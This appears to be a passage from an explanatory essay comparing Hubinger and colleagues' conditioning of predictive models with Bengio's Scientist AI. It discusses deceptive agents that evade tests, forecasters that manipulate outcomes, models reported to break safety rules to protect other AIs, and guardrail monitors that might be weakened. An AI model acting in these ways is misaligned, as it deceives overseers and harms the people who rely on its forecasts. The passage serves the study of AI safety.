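According to Hubinger and colleagues, the model could identify the record it is predicting by a definite description, such as "whatever appears on these websites from 2015 to 2022", or by considering every process that might have produced its data. The second approach is probably simpler to learn, but it might lead the model to conclude that its data come from a simulation run by a future AI, which could then control the model's predictions by choosing what happens in the simulation. Hubinger and colleagues doubt that any prompt could prevent this, and they concede that a deceptive agent may be one of the simplest networks that avoids the problem. Nobody can yet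 measure how complicated a goal is inside a network, so their argument gives some reason to think prediction is safer than other training goals but doesn't show that it is safe.

### Whether such a model could compete with agents

In 2023, Hubinger and colleagues thought a carefully prompted predictor could match an agent at any task that a group of highly capable people could do in a reasonable time, such as five years. A predictor can plan by predicting people who plan. They didn't expect the approach to work safely beyond that level, and hoped people would use it to solve alignment before stronger models arrived.

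They named two weaknesses. A predictor uses some of its capacity on details nobody cares about, such as which of two synonyms an author will choose. It also has to break problems into steps the way a person would, although different steps may be easy for a model. They considered the second weakness serious, and reinforcement learning has since targeted it directly by rewarding whatever chain of thought leads the model to a correct answer.

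Their optimism also depended on a guess that later training mostly directs abilities a model already has. Experiments on short problems largely support this guess, but practice seems to add more on long tasks, where an agent has to recover from its own mistakes. A company that used only careful prompting in 2026 would probably lose a good deal of performance on the work its customers pay most for.

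### Forecasts that make themselves true

A predictor's output can also change what it predicts. Suppose a model publishes the chance that a bank will fail this month. If the forecast is below 20 per cent, depositors ignore it and the bank fails 5 per cent of the time. If it is 20 per cent or higher, they rush to withdraw their money and the bank fails 99 per cent of the time.

| Published forecast | Chance that the bank then fails | Expected log loss |
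|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 5 per cent | 0.20 |
| 50 per cent | 99 per cent | 0.69 |
| 99 per cent | 99 per cent | 0.06 |

Forecasts of a 5 per cent and a 99 per cent chance that the bank will fail are both correct once published. The 99 per cent forecast ruins the bank, but it has the lower loss because a panic is easier to predict than an ordinary month. Hubinger and colleagues worry about this problem in general because the most predictable futures are often bad, and they point out that dead people, for example, are easier to predict than living ones.

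Pretraining neither rewards nor discourages choosing the 99 per cent forecast, because the model's forecasts can't affect any of the outcomes in its training data. Its behaviour once people act on its forecasts depends on how it generalises.

Further training after release can create the reward. If a company publishes forecasts from several versions of a model and keeps the most accurate version, it will keep the one that causes panics. Reinforcement learning that rewards accuracy would also favour forecasts that cause panics. According to the DeepMind report, a question-answering system trained in this way would be expected to benefit from steering its users. Ordinary gradient descent on the results has a less direct effect, because it treats each result as given and moves the forecast toward it. A model that began at 5 per cent would stay there, while one that began at 30 per cent would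 drift up to 99 per cent because nearly every bank would fail, without any search for the lower loss.

One remedy is to ask the predictor what would happen if nobody read its forecast. In this example, the answer is 5 per cent. People could make the question realistic by occasionally, at random, leaving a forecast unread. Hubinger and colleagues doubt that this is enough if other AIs can guess the forecast and act on it. Another proposal is to score several forecasters against one another, so that one can gain only what another loses. This removes their incentive to influence which action people take. In a toy environment, it also eliminated manipulation that the models had already learned.

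### Telling a predictor from an agent

Hubinger has proposed ways to test whether a model is an agent or a predictor. The simplest is to fill the prompt with examples of the model behaving badly. An agent that wants to behave well should still do so, whereas a predictor should infer that it is continuing the record of a badly behaved AI and keep behaving badly.

A related test gives the model information about other AIs. Suppose people could prove to it that most deceptive AIs trained in a similar way end up wanting some particular thing. A deceptive agent would have no reason to change its own goal, but a model that was only predicting a deceptive AI should switch to predicting one with that goal.

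Repeated sampling is a third check. Suppose 1 per cent of deceptive AIs would fall for a certain trap. Any one deceptive agent will probably avoid it every time, but a predictor of deceptive AIs should give the revealing answer about 1 per cent of the time. A tester who drew 500 answers from the predictor would then have a better than 99 per cent chance of seeing that answer at least once.

Each test can mislead, because an agent might reasonably learn from what other helpful AIs do, and a model won't respond to information it doesn't believe. Hubinger and colleagues also suggest asking a model whether it wants money or would resist being shut down, and comparing its answers with people's. A model whose answers were much more agentic than people's would probably be doing more than predicting a person. But a deceptive agent could give answers that made it look harmless.

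There is little evidence from base models. The team reports that davinci, the base model of GPT-3, also seemed to predict that a paper promising a full solution to alignment wouldn't contain one. Mentioning ARC changed the fine-tuned model's prediction but not davinci's. The base model that solved more competition problems when researchers made it start with "Alright" behaved as we'd expect a predictor to, because one word changed the kind of text it seemed to be continuing. Neither result is strong evidence about whether these models have goals, and companies keep the strongest base models private, so outsiders can't run the tests on them.

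### Scientist AI

Hubinger and colleagues try to prompt an ordinary language model safely, while Yoshua Bengio wants to change what the model learns. He thinks a model trained to imitate people may pick up human drives, including the wish to survive. *AI Safety* (2026) suggests that this could explain why some models break safety rules to protect other AIs, even though doing so doesn't help with the user's task.

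In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) studied whether good probability estimates could limit the harm an agent does. They tested the idea in toy settings small enough to calculate every probability exactly. In 2025, Bengio and a larger group proposed Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. One part would generate theories to explain data, and another would use those theories to answer questions. Both would track their uncertainty. Fornasiere and colleagues compare the ideal to the laws of physics, which predict that an apple will fall the same way no matter who is sleeping under the tree.

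Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, turned the proposal into a mathematical argument about its central component, the Predictor. Someone gives the Predictor a statement y and some context x, and it returns the probability that y is true. Its target is

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ)

Here P₀ is a broad starting distribution over possible explanations of the world, which favours short ones, and Dₙ is a fixed set of n observations. Training must use an error measure that is zero only when every answer matches this target. The target can still be wrong if the data are poor, but it doesn't include a goal of bringing anything about.

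### Separating facts from claims

Before training, software would rewrite the data to distinguish facts from claims. For example, the Flat Earth Society claims on its website that the Earth constantly accelerates upward. An ordinary language model learns to produce sentences like that in the right context. The Predictor would receive only the fact that the society made this claim in 2025. Developers would reserve unattributed statements, such as "the Earth accelerates upward", for measurements, computed results, proofs, and hypotheses whose truth the Predictor has to estimate.

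To make the Predictor estimate how likely claims are to be true, training must include the truth of each claim among the possible explanations of why someone made it. Suppose a claim starts with a 50 per cent chance of being true, and a certain kind of source would make it 80 per cent of the time if it were true and 30 per cent if it were false. One such report raises its probability to 73 per cent, and three independent reports raise it to 95 per cent. If two of the sources copied the other, the three reports provide no more evidence than one, so the data also include who said what, where and when.

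People could then ask such a system what is true without getting an imitation of what someone would say. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) argues that people can trust its high-confidence answers, but accepts that its answers might leave out things it has learned.

A second component, the Explainer, helps with hard questions. For a mathematical conjecture, it might propose the steps of a proof. The Predictor assigns a probability to each step, and the system averages over several such explanations. People can check the answer by reading the steps.

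### Keeping consequences out of training

Bengio and colleagues forbid any training signal that depends on what the Predictor's answers cause. Developers may train it to predict consequences, but they may not choose between versions by how well each did after release. This rules out keeping the bank forecaster that induced panic, as the company did. Developers can include later events in a new Predictor's training data, but only as ordinary observations.

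They also define this neutrality mathematically, in terms of what happens when someone swaps future outcomes that the past gives no reason to tell apart. In their example, a number moves up or down by one at each step, and the published forecast influences which way it goes. Swapping up and down leaves the problem unchanged, so a neutral predictor's answers must have the same symmetry. If its forecasts pull the number toward 10 from one side of zero, they must pull it equally toward −10 from the other, so the predictor can't steer the number to 10 from everywhere. It could still steer the number to zero, because the swap leaves zero where it is. The definition therefore rules out many hidden goals, but not all.

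For self-fulfilling forecasts, the Predictor treats publication as an action whose effects it has to estimate. A forecast q is consistent if

q = Q(y | x, do(publish q))

where Q is the Predictor's answer. In the bank example, 5 and 99 per cent both pass. Software outside the Predictor then chooses between them by a written rule that people can inspect, such as "publish the one with the lower risk of harm". With that rule, it would publish 5 per cent.

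The same software can use the Predictor as a guardrail. It compares the probability of a specified harm if the system acts with the probability if it does nothing, and blocks the action if the log-odds rise too far. *AI Safety* gives the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch. Suppose the patch would raise the chance of a serious failure from 1 to 5 per cent. The log-odds rise by

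ln(0.05 / 0.95) − ln(0.01 / 0.99) ≈ 1.65

With a limit of 1, the guardrail would block the patch.

### What the 2026 proof establishes

Even with an honest target, an imperfect Predictor might be dangerous partway through training. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if using it behind its own guardrail would raise the risk of a specified harm above a set limit. Their main theorem bounds the chance that training has produced one at any given step:

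chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

When networks are grouped by the size of their prediction error, R is the largest share of dangerous networks in any group before training begins. C is the most that training can multiply that share within a group. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous network would be at most one in a million.

They expect R to be tiny because serious harm takes many coordinated mistakes. They imagine a mental-health chatbot that slowly harms 100 users by sending each of them 100 dangerous replies. The guardrail would have to misjudge all 10,000 replies. If 1 per cent of Predictors made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share that made all of them would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^(−20,000).

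We can learn little about real networks from that number, because their mistakes usually have shared causes. If one network in 1,000 misunderstood the same sign of distress in every conversation, R would be about one in 1,000. Bengio and colleagues say that the theorem doesn't assume independence, and that such a consistent misunderstanding would count as dangerous. But the theorem doesn't show that these misunderstandings are rare, which is the hard part and has to be done separately.

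They expect C to be small because nothing in training steers toward the dangerous networks. That seems reasonable for deliberate steering, but accidental connections are harder to exclude, since the same shortcut could lower the error on most questions and hide a particular risk. Nobody can calculate C or R in practice. R is especially hard to estimate for a good Predictor because it concerns untrained networks that happen to predict well, and nobody will find one by chance. Researchers could disprove a proposed value by finding many dangerous networks, but failing to find them wouldn't confirm it.

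Bengio and colleagues also offer a simpler result for readers who reject the assumption about C. With enough computing power, the Predictor approaches its honest target, and the guarded system becomes as safe as one that used the target directly. They have to assume that a system using the target would be safe, because many acceptable risks can add up to an unacceptable one, and because the data may not reveal every hazard.

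The theorem in LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) covers much less than the paper's phrase "a fundamental shift in the development of safe AI" suggests. It leaves out misuse, honest mistakes, deliberately manipulated data, and groups of Predictors that interact. People could also still build the Predictor into an agent. Bengio and colleagues state this limit in their abstract and leave the safety of such agents to later work.

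### Objections and replies

Many people expect any sufficiently capable system to seek power, because power helps with almost any goal, including accurate prediction. Bengio and colleagues reply that this applies to a system that has accuracy as a goal, and that their training never selects a Predictor for making the world easier to predict. This is a convincing argument that the reward doesn't encourage power-seeking, but it doesn't rule out a goal that arises by accident inside the network. For that case, they rely on the argument that dangerous networks are rare.

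A Predictor might also have learned information that never shows up in its answers. The Explainer is supposed to help, because the reasons it gives must contribute to the prediction and be consistent with one another. Bengio and colleagues accept that some knowledge may be impossible to put into words, and that they have only partly solved this problem.

Another objection is that outside mathematics and science, nearly all the data would be claims, so the Predictor might learn "it is true that" as just another way people talk. Bengio and colleagues answer that a real fact explains many claims at once, across authors and languages, so learning facts is the simplest way to explain the data. They treat this as an assumption to test. Popular myths would be a good test, because thousands of people repeat them in much the same words, and the shared cause is other people's writing rather than a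 fact.

The warning from Hubinger and colleagues about simulations applies here too. Scientist AI starts from a distribution that gives some weight to every possible explanation, presumably including the one that a hostile AI produced the data. Bengio and colleagues reply that if this explanation came to dominate, people would see it when they asked the Predictor to explain its predictions. The Predictor would also estimate a high risk of harm, so the guardrail would block more. That would make the system useless before it became dangerous, provided the guardrail had been set to count the hostile AI's expected actions as harm.

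Critics also argue that a capable system must be active, because it has to run experiments and look things up. LawZero would give those jobs to the surrounding software, which would act under rules people can read. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio in 2026, said the demand for agents had been the biggest practical objection to the design. He reported that Bengio had extended the design and now believed the Predictor could become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. The July 2026 proof doesn't cover that extension.

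### Whether it could arrive first

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Bengio said his approach needs only a different training objective and different data processing. According to Wiblin, he also thinks it need not cost more than current methods and that developers could build it in stages. Critics doubted that it would work as well in practice, and thought it might come too late to matter because progress at the leading companies has become so fast and expensive.

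The published results support the critics on timing. The 2024 work used toy problems, and the 2026 paper sets out requirements but no finished method for separating facts from claims. No one has compared a trained Scientist AI with a leading language model. Meanwhile, GPT-6 Astra can already finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

Bengio and colleagues don't plan to start from an existing language model, which would have learned by imitating people, so LawZero would have to pay for its own pretraining. They thank the Gates Foundation, Schmidt Futures, the UK's research agency ARIA and several other charities and public funders for support. Pretraining DeepSeek-V3 took about $5.3 million of computing power at the rental price DeepSeek used, not counting staff or earlier experiments. Grants could plausibly pay for a model of that size, though rewriting trillions of words as facts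 and claims would add to the cost. The leading models of late 2026 almost certainly cost far more. As an experiment, Bengio and colleagues suggest retraining an existing language model with their objective, which would be a cheaper way to find out whether it makes a model more honest.

The Predictor wouldn't have to become generally capable before agents do if it were used as a guardrail. A company could have it check each action its agent proposed, and *AI Safety* recommends combining this with independent checks and controls on the rest of the system. But the Predictor would have to understand what a stronger agent was proposing. If it couldn't follow a complicated software patch, it could honestly report a high risk and block the patch. A company whose guardrail blocked most of its agent's work would soon be tempted to raise the risk limit or switch the guardrail off.
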